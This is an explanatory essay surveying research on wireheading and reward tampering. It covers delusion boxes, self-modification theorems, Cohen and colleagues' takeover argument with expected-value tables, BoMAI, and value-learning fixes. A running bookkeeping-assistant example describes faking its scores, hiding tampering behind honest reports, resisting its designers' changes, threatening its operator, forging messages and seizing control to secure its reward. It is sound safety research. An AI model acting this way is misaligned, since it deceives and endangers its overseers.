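| Realistic | The present one | Stop filing reports | 0 | 900 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns the maximum is an optimal choice, even if the agent can foresee how the switch will change its behaviour.

An ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes and might make one by accident. Everitt and colleagues count physical damage as self-modification, such as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its computer. They expect this ignorance in agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. AIXI is defined as separate from its environment, which is an assumption of that kind.

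The theorem about realistic agents is the reassuring one. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by its original utility function. The proof treats choosing the next policy as part of the current action. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so a policy that would act worse after any possible percept lowers its current expected utility. The agent therefore doesn't choose that policy, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so, a condition that Everitt and colleagues drop.

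The theorem also implies that a realistic agent resists changes its designers want to make. If the firm decided to replace the assistant's scores with a count of correct invoices, the assistant would expect its future self to pass up chances to earn points, so it would have a reason to prevent the change. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues want later work to replace this assumption by letting the agent learn the consequences.

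Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that permanently sets its utility function to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the command, but a realistic agent would not, because it would win fewer games afterwards and so do worse by its current utility function, which counts the rewards for winning. However, they add in a footnote that the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program so that it sends high rewards for lost games.

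The footnote matters a great deal for the bookkeeping assistant, because a realistic assistant would value the device on the cable at 999 points. If a 1 arrives every evening, its present function returns the same value whether the 1 comes from the operator or from the device. Judging the future by its present function therefore leads the assistant to protect that function and to feed it false scores.

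Requiring an agent to prove that a change is useful before making it doesn't prevent wireheading either. The Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful according to its present utility function. Ring and Orseau point out that it would still use the delusion box. Hibbard proposed computing utility from a learned model of the world to address this second kind of interference.

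Both kinds can occur inside one computer, which makes them easy to confuse. If the firm replaced the operator with a scoring program on the assistant's own processor, editing that program would look like self-modification, but it would change only `day.score`, the input to `value`. A realistic assistant would edit the scoring program while protecting `value` from change.

A designer might try to write a ban on tampering into the goal itself. A history function can take the agent's actions as input as well as its percepts, and Everitt and colleagues see this as its main advantage over a reward, because it can prevent the agent from manipulating the reward signal. The assistant's function could count a day as 0 if the assistant had sent any command to the keypad that day. This would stop the obvious attempts, but the assistant could also write a friendly email asking the caretaker to fit a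 new part to the cable. A function that receives only text might not distinguish this email from any other message about office repairs. Recognising it as tampering requires knowledge of what the part does, so the designer again faces the problem of looking inside the agent's model.

### When a change of goal pays

Even an agent that judges the future by its present goal will sometimes give up its abilities, or the goal itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment in which a utility-maximising agent modifies itself so that it can only ever take some default action, because doing so brings more reward than it could get any other way.

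Suppose someone offers the assistant a score of 1 every evening for 1,000 days if it replaces itself with a program that files the same blank report each day. The offer is worth 1,000 points and honest work is worth 900, so the assistant should accept if it is more than 90% sure that the offer is genuine. If the offer is fake, the assistant gets almost nothing and can no longer do anything about it. Ring and Orseau call an agent "mortal" if it can change its code in a way that leaves it unable to pursue its goals.

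An agent with a goal about the world would also accept a suitable version of the gambit. The invoice-counting assistant should agree to become a simpleton if this led the firm to hire a team of accountants who would pay more invoices correctly than the assistant could. But the firm would have to spend a great deal to make this offer, whereas anyone with access to the reward-sum assistant's cable could make that assistant an equally tempting offer for the price of the device.

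People can also give an agent a reason to change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced system might change its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, or resisting blackmail. This only works if others can observe at least part of that function. If the firm's programmers could read the assistant's code, and would give it a perfect score every evening once `value` counted correct invoices instead of scores, rewriting `value` would bring 1,000 points by the old standard. The assistant would make the change to get those points, even though it would no longer want them afterwards.

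These cases don't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that an agent's percepts don't depend on how it modifies itself. That assumption fails here because other people reward the agent for the modification.

### Omohundro's chess machine

Omohundro seems to contradict Ring and Orseau. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he claimed that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their systems for measuring utility from corruption. He compared false measurements with counterfeit money. A society uses money to reward what it values, which tempts people to print their own, so it makes banknotes hard to copy and has police look for forgers. Omohundro expected AI systems to develop similar defences against counterfeit utility.

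His example is a machine whose utility is the total number of chess games it will win. It counts its wins in a memory register, and it could increase the count without playing. But if its model of the world represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that a version of itself that did this would win fewer games, because it would spend its time increasing the count instead of playing. It will therefore reject the change and guard against similar ones.

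Omohundro made clear that this argument depends on the machine's goal being to win, not to increase the register. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk based on the paper, he considered a chess robot told to make the register as large as possible, and agreed that it would just increment the number. He compared this with the experiments that gave wireheading its name, in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains refused food and kept pressing a button that stimulated those centres. He said that whether a system is vulnerable depends on exactly how its designers formulate its utility function.

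The paper suggests that people are vulnerable to wireheading because pleasure signals that we are getting what we want, and drugs can produce the signal even when we aren't. If chess machines had evolved without access to their own internals, evolution might have given them the goal of maximising a counter, because the counter would always have matched the number of games they won. The two would differ only once a machine could reach its counter.

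Something like this happened in Eurisko, a learning program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976. Eurisko rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. Omohundro recounts that one rule only found highly rated rules and added its own name to the list of rules that had suggested them. It got a very high rating because it appeared to deserve some of the credit for everything. The rule spread because the rating measured recorded credit instead of real contributions, without any plan by Eurisko to deceive itself.

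Omohundro therefore agrees with Ring and Orseau about the two chess machines. Omohundro's claim holds for systems with goals about the world, provided their models represent those goals correctly. Ring and Orseau's claim holds for systems whose utility is a reward, a recognisable observation or a successful prediction. The remaining disagreement is about how many advanced systems will belong to each group. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to work out what their goals are and write them down explicitly. That would help a system whose register stood for another goal. But if the register is the system's whole goal, stating that goal more clearly will leave it just as easy to satisfy by tampering.

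Others are less confident that greater intelligence will prevent wireheading. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, acknowledges that many people expect rational machines to refuse it, but concludes that it remains an unsolved problem for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, presents the argument that agents may avoid wireheading because it would satisfy their goals less well by their current beliefs and values, but he calls this speculative and says that experience with real systems may prove it wrong. The reward-sum assistant's current beliefs and values support tampering, because it expects tampering to earn 999 points.

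Even this assistant would protect its reward channel from corruption that lowers its scores. It would ask for a repair if a loose wire turned scores of 0.9 into 0.6, and it would try to stop a hostile colleague from typing zeros. But it would have no reason of its own to report a fault that turned 0.6 into 0.9. An assistant that wanted correct books, and used the scores as evidence of its mistakes, would want both faults repaired.

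## Would a wireheading system be harmless?

Once the device on the cable sends a 1 every evening, nothing the assistant does can raise that evening's score. This suggests a reassuring view of wireheading, in which a system with maximal reward has nothing more to gain and so would sit idle. The firm would lose only the assistant's bookkeeping.

The reply is that the assistant's goal is to maximize its total reward over all its remaining days, so it still has a reason to keep the reward coming. The firm would stop paying for an assistant that no longer did the books, and anyone who found the device would remove it. The assistant might go on filing honest reports as cover. It might also try to make sure that nobody could ever disconnect it.

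### What security is worth

Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 today, and each night there is a probability $h$ that something ends its rewards for good. If each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$, the expected total is

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the total is $1/h$. Cutting the nightly risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the expected number of rewarded days from 100 to 1,000, and cutting it to 0.01% raises the number to 10,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first cut raises the value only from about 9.2 to 9.9, and removing the risk altogether would raise it to 10. Such a system would give up less than one day's reward to eliminate the risk.

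This matters because an attempt to become secure can fail. Suppose a wireheading system that keeps quiet faces a 0.1% risk of being interrupted each night. It could instead try to take control of everything that might interrupt it. The attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding and cutting the nightly risk to 0.001%, but if it fails, the system gets nothing.

| How far ahead the system looks | Expected value of keeping quiet | Expected value of the attempt |
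|---|---|---|
| Forever, without discounting | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 days | 632 | 697 |
| 100 days | 95 | 70 |
| Forever, with a discount factor of 0.9 | 9.9 | 7.0 |

All four systems have the same perfect reward and the same opportunity, but two of them would leave people alone. The bookkeeping assistant, with 1,000 days ahead of it, would narrowly favor making the attempt. The danger therefore depends on the horizon, meaning how far into the future the system gives rewards significant weight. However, a short horizon only discourages precautions that sacrifice reward or put it at risk. Every system in the table would take extra security if it could get it without either.

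### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, that a sufficiently advanced reward maximiser would probably be catastrophic. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

His example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so nobody has to worry about an operator misjudging the work. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number in the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward equals the number in the camera's picture. The assistant had the same kind of uncertainty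 about whether its score was the operator's opinion or whatever was in the memory cell.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to work out early on what each game rewards.
2. The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost. If it cared about only its next five rewards and thought one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other, it shouldn't bother.
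3. The agent has no overwhelming built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. Cohen thinks a chess program would violate this assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer on it that scores the game. An agent whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the camera hypothesis at little extra cost.
4. Testing is cheap. The agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis.
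5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward, even against human opposition.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that maximises the number its camera sees, and the last two make that agent dangerous. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary for general readers in The Conversation, explains that more energy can always reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, such as an asteroid, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth, and the researchers expect that it would leave too little for anyone to survive. Cohen points out that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but energy use doesn't lower a sum of rewards. If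 the agent could reduce its chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so.

This conclusion applies to the first row of the table, where the future has no end and no discount. With a limit of 1,000 days, the assistant would have much less to gain from the later stages of the fortress. At a nightly risk of 0.001%, it already expects about 995 points, so perfect security could add only about 5. It would still want those points, but it wouldn't risk much to get them.

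### Objections to the argument

One interviewer suggested that an agent would hack its own code first because that would be much easier than taking over the world. On this view, the agent would fill its own memory cell with 1s and cause no further trouble. Cohen replied that no hypothesis about the world predicts much long-term reward from the hack alone, because people would notice and shut the agent down. To keep getting reward, the agent would also have to stop them from resetting the cell.

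The same reasoning limits Cohen's argument to very capable systems. He doubts that it applies to an agent that can't take over the world, because people would switch such an agent off if it did anything that looked bad. The weak bookkeeping assistant cooperated for this reason. Developers may therefore not see many small, harmless cases of wireheading before a serious one, unless weak systems overestimate their chances or don't look far ahead.

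The interviewers also asked whether trainers could show the agent the trick with the paper and tell it that those rewards don't count. If they pressed a button whenever a reward was false, the camera hypothesis would become "reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is only a little more complicated. Cohen is interested in whether trainers could add enough such complications to make the agent ignore the hypothesis, which would make the third assumption false.

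Another proposal is to have other advanced AI systems guard against a takeover. Cohen replies that guards of the same kind would intervene in their own rewards if they could. A more capable agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Even two equally matched agents would do better by sharing, since one system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards. This is a good reason not to appoint guards that maximise their own long-term reward. The argument is much weaker for a guard that cares only about today's reward, because a promise of reward forever is worth very little to it.

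Some critics, including Alex Turner in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, argue that it is a mistake to describe reinforcement learning systems as wanting reward. Interviewers put a version of this argument to Cohen, in which training selects systems according to reward, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the selected systems need not care about reward or know that it exists. Cohen replied that an agent that meets new tasks has to treat some observation as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. For example, a chat assistant that learned to make people say "perfect, that's great" could get the same input by tampering with the microphone. This reply is strongest for systems that keep learning their goals from feedback, and may not apply to a system that finished training with a fixed goal and no longer consults any signal about it.

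### An agent that cares only until the door opens

If the danger comes from a long horizon, designers could build an agent with a short one. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter design such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and present it as an exception to Omohundro's claim that agents tend to seek power whatever their goals.

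BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its text, replies and types in rewards. It chooses actions to maximise reward for the current episode only. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

Suppose the firm used the bookkeeping assistant in this way, with one episode per day. The assistant would gain nothing by persuading the operator to fit a device to the cable after she left, because the device would start working only once that day's scores were in, and the assistant's goal covers only that day's scores. Money, allies and spare computers outside the room would be useless to it for the same reason. It may still have an incentive to gain power over what happens inside the room.

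An agent with a short horizon tries to maximize reward only in the present episode, but it can still use the record of every earlier episode to improve its predictions. BoMAI also lets a human mentor control some episodes, and there is a proof that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. People outside benefit only through what the operator understands and brings out of the room, so BoMAI is more limited than an assistant that pays the invoices itself.

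The incentive depends on what the agent believes. BoMAI might suspect that its true reward is the number stored in its computer's memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis predicts the past as well as the harmless one does. Acting on this suspicion, BoMAI could try to get the operator to start some process that would alter the stored number after she left.

To deal with this, the designers make BoMAI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict an episode. A hypothesis that models outside events while the door is closed should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. The designers assume that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. From this, they prove that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless hypotheses, with a probability that approaches 1 as the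 penalty on memory increases. Their evidence for the assumption is that successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but falls far short of establishing the assumption.

The proof doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it reaches this state. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, gives only an informal argument for that period: the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Like AIXI, BoMAI is also impossible to run, because it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

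BoMAI could still mislead its operator, since it gains from answers that convince her whether or not they are correct. Its designers consider this a fault that people can fix by trial and error, because it doesn't threaten anyone outside. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards. They answer that it could cause such damage only through her, so she could defeat the threat by doing nothing once she left. That is fair if she recognises the threat, but she might also carry out a harmful plan without knowing it. The agent would have no reason to want or prevent that harm.

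In the interview, Cohen warned about agents that care about the reward they get before a timer runs out. If such an agent can break the timer, the safe length of an episode depends on how long that takes, not on how long it takes to conquer the world.

### AIXI and the anvil

The calculations so far assume a system that knows it can be switched off, but AIXI may not know this. *Embedded Agency* contrasts AIXI with an imaginary agent called Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as the world around her. Emmy can learn about herself by studying those pieces, but AIXI can't, because none of its hypotheses contains the process that chooses its actions.

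*the problem with aixi* explores the consequences in a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for its author and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI. Xia asks what an AIXI-like robot would expect to experience after an anvil smashed its processor. Rob answers that it would expect more percepts, because the simplest programs that fit its history keep producing them. If it had learned about its camera, it might expect to see better without the lens. It could watch other machines break without concluding that it was the same kind of machine.

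Xia suggests using punishments to teach the robot to avoid danger. Rob answers that the robot would learn what its programmers considered deadly rather than what actually was. It would also notice that punishments came only when somebody's hand was near the button, and might test a cliff edge once nobody was watching. Xia then proposes adding programs that can halt, so that AIXI can represent its own end. Rob replies that for any program that reproduces the robot's history and then halts, a simpler one reproduces the same history and continues.

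An AIXI that wireheaded would therefore have a reason to guard the keypad's cable, because its programs can describe the cable and predict the zeros that would arrive if somebody cut it. But it might take its own processor apart in search of a better signal. People nearby would still be at risk, since the robot could do a lot of damage before it disabled itself. The flaw would also make a robot useless for ordinary work, so developers would have a strong reason to correct it.

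### Rewards below zero

Hutter had already co-written a paper that gives AIXI something closer to an idea of death, without anyone having to write a definition of death into the agent. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the fact that AIXI's beliefs can leave some probability unassigned to any next percept, which *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* later discussed. The 2016 paper treats this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and proves that an agent with such beliefs behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0.

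Death always counts as 0, so whether the agent avoids it depends on the range of its other rewards. The first results concern AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows the true environment. If its rewards are never negative and it has some option worth more than 0, AIμ won't take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all its rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

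If rewards are shifted to a scale from −1 to 0, a system that has already wireheaded receives the perfect reward of 0, which is also the value of being dead. The assistant with the device on its cable would then gain nothing by reducing its risk of shutdown, however far ahead it looked. It would still resist a repair that brought back the operator's scores of −0.1, and it might destroy itself to avoid one. This result depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. Under the worst-case interpretation that Wyeth and Hutter explore, the agent would treat the missing probability as a reward of −1 at every later step and try to avoid it.

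AIXI doesn't know its environment, and its estimated chance of dying falls the longer it survives. Suppose an AIXI assistant starts with two programs that are equally likely to describe its environment. They make the same predictions, except that in one of them the assistant has a 1% chance of dying each day. Each day it survives is slight evidence for the safe program. After 500 days the odds favour the safe program by about 150 to 1, and the assistant's estimate of the daily risk has fallen from 0.5% to less than 0.01%, even if the true risk was 1% all along. Each step is correct reasoning, but the only strong evidence for the dangerous program would be the assistant's death, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, for the actions AIXI actually takes, its estimated chance of death falls to zero in the long run.

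Rob and these researchers disagree about whether AIXI can consider its own death, but they all expect a long-lived AIXI to give it too little weight. AIXI may still believe that an untried action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. It becomes sure that a risky action is safe only by taking it and surviving. A wireheading AIXI that had survived many dangers would see little point in protecting its processor from them, though it would still guard against interruptions it had experienced, such as a week of zeros.

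Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent designed to seek its own end would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into something much more dangerous. They accept that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design. They also warn that agents people can build may behave differently from the uncomputable agents in their analysis. With a weak system, negative scores would also mean that the firm could not deter it by threatening to switch it off.

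## Can the goal be tied to a model of the world instead?

An assistant that tries to maximize the number of correctly paid invoices has no use for a device on the keypad's cable, because a false score doesn't pay any invoices. Its designer needs a utility function that applies to the state of the world, even though the assistant receives only percepts. One solution is for the assistant to infer the state of the world from its history and then evaluate that inferred state.

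### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard wrote *Model-based Utility Functions* to show how an agent could have a reason to refuse Ring and Orseau's delusion box. He started from how people judge things they can't see. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from that belief. A film wouldn't mislead him about the real world, because he knows films are make-believe.

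His agent first looks for the single program that best explains its interaction history $h$:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\,P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in the history, given the agent's actions. These programs can make random choices, so one program can describe a noisy world that AIXI would describe with a mixture of many. Call the winning program $q_0$. It has internal states, such as a variable for whether the operator is at her desk, and $z$ is one possible sequence of those states. The agent then calculates its utility from the model:

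$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The function $u_{q_0}$ rates what happened inside the model, and the agent averages the ratings over all the things that might have happened, weighted by their probability given its history. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the operator got what she wanted today, and the function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the day's average rating is 0.7.

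Since the model doesn't exist when the designers write the goal, Hibbard suggests they supply a specification, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and software that matches it to something in the model. A temporary utility function drives the agent to explore until its model is good enough, and then the permanent one replaces it. Hibbard assumes the matching software exists, so the proposal does not address most of the difficulty of finding the operator in a learned model.

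### Two small worlds with a delusion box

The world in Hibbard's first example has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses $r$ correctly. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was true at the previous step, but there is a 1% chance that this value is flipped. The agent can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it sees in place of $s$ and $v$.

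The agent can discover that a world exists behind the box. With the box off, what it sees usually repeats every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven, so there must be a third variable that the agent can't see. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle has usually moved on by the right number of steps, so something must have kept it going while the box was on. Hibbard wrote a short program to check 1,458 simple candidates for the rules of this world, and only the true rules matched the cycle.

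Once the agent knows the rules, guessing $r$ is easy with the box off, because $r$ always equals the $s$ it saw one step earlier. With the box on, the agent has to extrapolate from the last thing it really saw, and it misses the reversals that happen 1% of the time. After 100 steps its guesses would be right only about two thirds of the time, and eventually they would be no better than chance. The agent's model predicts this decline, so the agent leaves the box off.

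In the second example, the goal is about something the agent can see. A variable keeps the same value for four steps and then takes a new value at random, and the agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. With the box off, the agent is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5.

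Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would do the opposite and use the box to get 1 at every step. With the box off, the two agents would behave the same way.

Ring and Orseau's argument doesn't apply to Hibbard's utility, even though it is still a function of the interaction history, because that history includes the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If the agent programs the box and then sees a long run of successes, it uses its model to attribute them to the box. A utility function that took only the percepts as input couldn't distinguish this run from a real one.

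Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that every agent of this kind would refuse the box. He also points out that if the world were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned its rules would no longer need to observe it. Such an agent would neither gain nor lose by using the box. The specification might also match nothing in the learned model, in which case the agent would fail or have to keep looking. Hibbard replies that a reward also depends on assumptions about the world, since its designers have to know that the signal will accurately indicate what the agent should do.

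### The assistant with a world-model goal

Suppose the assistant's utility is the number of days on which the operator is well served, according to the assistant's model. If the assistant fitted the device to the cable and stopped filing reports, its model would predict a score of 1 every evening but also that the operator would get nothing she needed, so the plan would have a utility of 0.

The assistant could also fit the device and keep working. Suppose that every 20 days the operator changes her mind about whether she wants short or detailed reports, and that her first score afterwards shows which she prefers. With honest scores, the assistant has an even chance of getting the first report right and gets the other 19 right, so it serves her well on an average of 975 days out of 1,000. With the device sending a 1 every evening, it would never find out what she wanted and would serve her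 well on only about 500. This assistant needs the scores to learn what she wants, so it has a reason to protect the cable.

Hibbard expects that agents with such goals may also try to observe more of the world. The assistant might ask for access to the firm's bank statements, which would be useful, or it might read the operator's private messages to find out what she really thought of its reports.

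A goal about the world can still lead to wireheading if it is about the wrong part of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent's sensors are part of the environment's state, so a utility function on states can depend only on what a sensor reports. For the assistant, "the memory cell contains a 1" is a fact about the office, just as "the supplier has been paid" is. An agent whose goal was to have a 1 in the memory cell would install the device however good its model was.

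Everitt and Hutter therefore separate the state of the sensors from the state of the rest of the world, which they call the inner state. If the utility function gives the same value to any two states that differ only in the sensors, then distorting the sensors doesn't help the agent achieve its goal. This rules out the device, but the agent can still cheat in other ways. The operator typing a 1 is part of the inner state, so an assistant that wanted her to type 1s would leave the cable alone and might threaten her instead.

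### Rating AIXI's programs directly

Hibbard's agent relies on one model at a time, whereas AIXI keeps every program that fits its history. A variant of AIXI proposed on LessWrong applies the utility function to each of these programs. In AIXI's decision rule, the sum of rewards is the same for all the programs that predict a given future, so we can move it inside the sum over programs without changing the result. We can then replace it with a utility function $u$ that takes the program and the agent's actions as input:

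$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}u(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

A program and a sequence of actions together determine everything that happens in that program's world, including things that never affect the agent's percepts. The function $u$ can run the program and assign a value to the outcome based on any part of that world. The reward is still among the percepts, but the agent now uses it only as evidence about which programs are true.

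Suppose two programs fit everything the assistant has received, and both print the same scores and messages whatever the assistant does. In the first, which is 100 bits long, the payments the assistant sends through a fast new banking service reach the suppliers. In the second, which is 103 bits long, the service loses the payments and nobody ever finds out, so the operator believes she is well served when she isn't. The first program has eight times the weight of the second, so the assistant gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9.

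The assistant can pay 20 invoices a day through the fast service or 18 through the old one, and the old one works in both programs. The operator likes speed, and both programs predict that she will type 0.9 for the fast service and 0.8 for the old one. An assistant that maximizes its total score will choose the fast service. If $u$ instead counts the invoices that are actually paid, the fast service has an expected value of 8/9 × 20, or about 17.8, and the old one has 18, so the assistant will choose the old service and accept the lower score. Hibbard's agent would keep only the 100-bit program and choose the fast service, unless that program itself included some chance of lost payments.

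The new formula can therefore express a preference about things nobody will ever observe, but the basis for such a preference can be weak. The two programs produce the same percepts, so no experience can change the odds of 8 to 1. If the second program were one bit longer, its probability would fall to 1/17 and the fast service would be worth about 18.8, so the assistant would switch. The programs' lengths depend partly on which universal machine the designers chose to run them.

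One reader on LessWrong doubted that the formula prevents wireheading, since the designers would still have to identify which programs contain a delusion box. The proposer replied that AIXI already considers both a given program and others that imitate its messages while something else happens in the background. This reply is good if $u$ can detect what is happening in the background.

A more serious objection is that, in a world at least as complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs describes the world completely and accurately. The surviving programs are approximations, selected for how well they predict percepts and not for whether they get the state of the operator's invoices right.

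For example, a 95-bit program might print the right scores and bank confirmations without representing any suppliers. It would have 32 times the weight of the 100-bit program. If $u$ returned 0 for this program whatever the assistant did, because it contained no invoices, the assistant's choice would depend on the other two programs, which would now have a combined probability of about 3%. If $u$ instead counted the confirmations as the closest match for paid invoices, the assistant would in effect have a sensory goal again.

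### Learning what to value

Both of these designs need a finished utility function from the start. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that learns its utility function instead. He argued that an agent built to maximise rewards will alter its environment to get them, whether or not this achieves what its designers wanted.

Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it revises as its history grows. It rates an action $a$ by

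$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete future history, $P(h\mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes the action, and $P(u\mid h)$ is the probability the agent would then give to $u$ being the right utility function. The agent therefore judges each future by what it would believe about its goal in that future.

The post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at work or at home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to her wanting it at work, and delivering to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to her workplace then has an expected value of 0.6. Asking her first has a value of 0.95, because the drone will know where to go once she answers, and the delay subtracts 0.05. A drone that judged every future by its present beliefs would see no benefit in asking, because it would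 still value a delivery to her home at only 0.4 even after she said she wanted the sandwich there.

The rule's weak point is the procedure for updating $P(u\mid h)$. If the workplace is much closer, the drone might forge a message from the customer saying that she is at work. A good procedure would ignore the message, because the history records that the drone sent it. But somebody has to write a procedure that also recognises much less obvious forgeries.

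### Treating rewards as evidence

Everitt and Hutter make Dewey's idea more definite in what they call value reinforcement learning. People still supply rewards, but the agent uses them as evidence about an unknown true utility function $u^*$. When the agent's action leads to a state $s$, a supervisor judges its utility to be $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent receives $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ describes how the state of the sensors affects the signal. For the bookkeeping assistant, $\check r$ is the score that the operator types and $r$ is the score that arrives. An intact cable leaves the score unchanged, while the device turns every score into a 1.

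The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, contains ordinary predictions: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that reward $r$ arrives in that state. The second, $C$, is about what is valuable: $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the candidates that give state $s$ a utility of exactly $r$. The value of an action is

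$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

This formula alone doesn't prevent wireheading. After the agent receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, the only remaining candidates give $s$ a utility of $r$, so the expected utility of $s$ is always $r$. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent using this formula without restriction is equivalent to one that maximises reward.

Their example is a chess agent that can either keep the position level or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that rates a loss at −1, and 1/3 to one that rates it at +1. Both rate a level position at 0. If the agent fixes its sensor to report 1 and then loses deliberately, only the function that rates a loss at +1 fits the report. The agent has then changed the evidence to support a goal that is easier to satisfy. Because it expects to become certain that losing was right, it rates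 this plan at 1 and the level position at 0.

Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent to take an action only if its two sets of beliefs agree about the rewards that would follow:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r \text{ and every state } s \text{ with } B(s\mid a)>0$$

Suppose the assistant considers fitting the device and filing a blank report. It predicts with certainty that a 1 will arrive, so $B(1\mid s)=1$. Hardly any candidate for what the operator wants would give full marks to a blank report, so $C(1\mid s)$ might be 0.01. The two numbers don't match, so the assistant isn't allowed to take this action. The test uses only these two probabilities, which a designer can get even from a model people can't read. Nobody has to find the cable in the assistant's model or list the possible ways to tamper.

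The central theorem follows in two lines. For a permitted action, we can replace $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$ and apply Bayes' rule:

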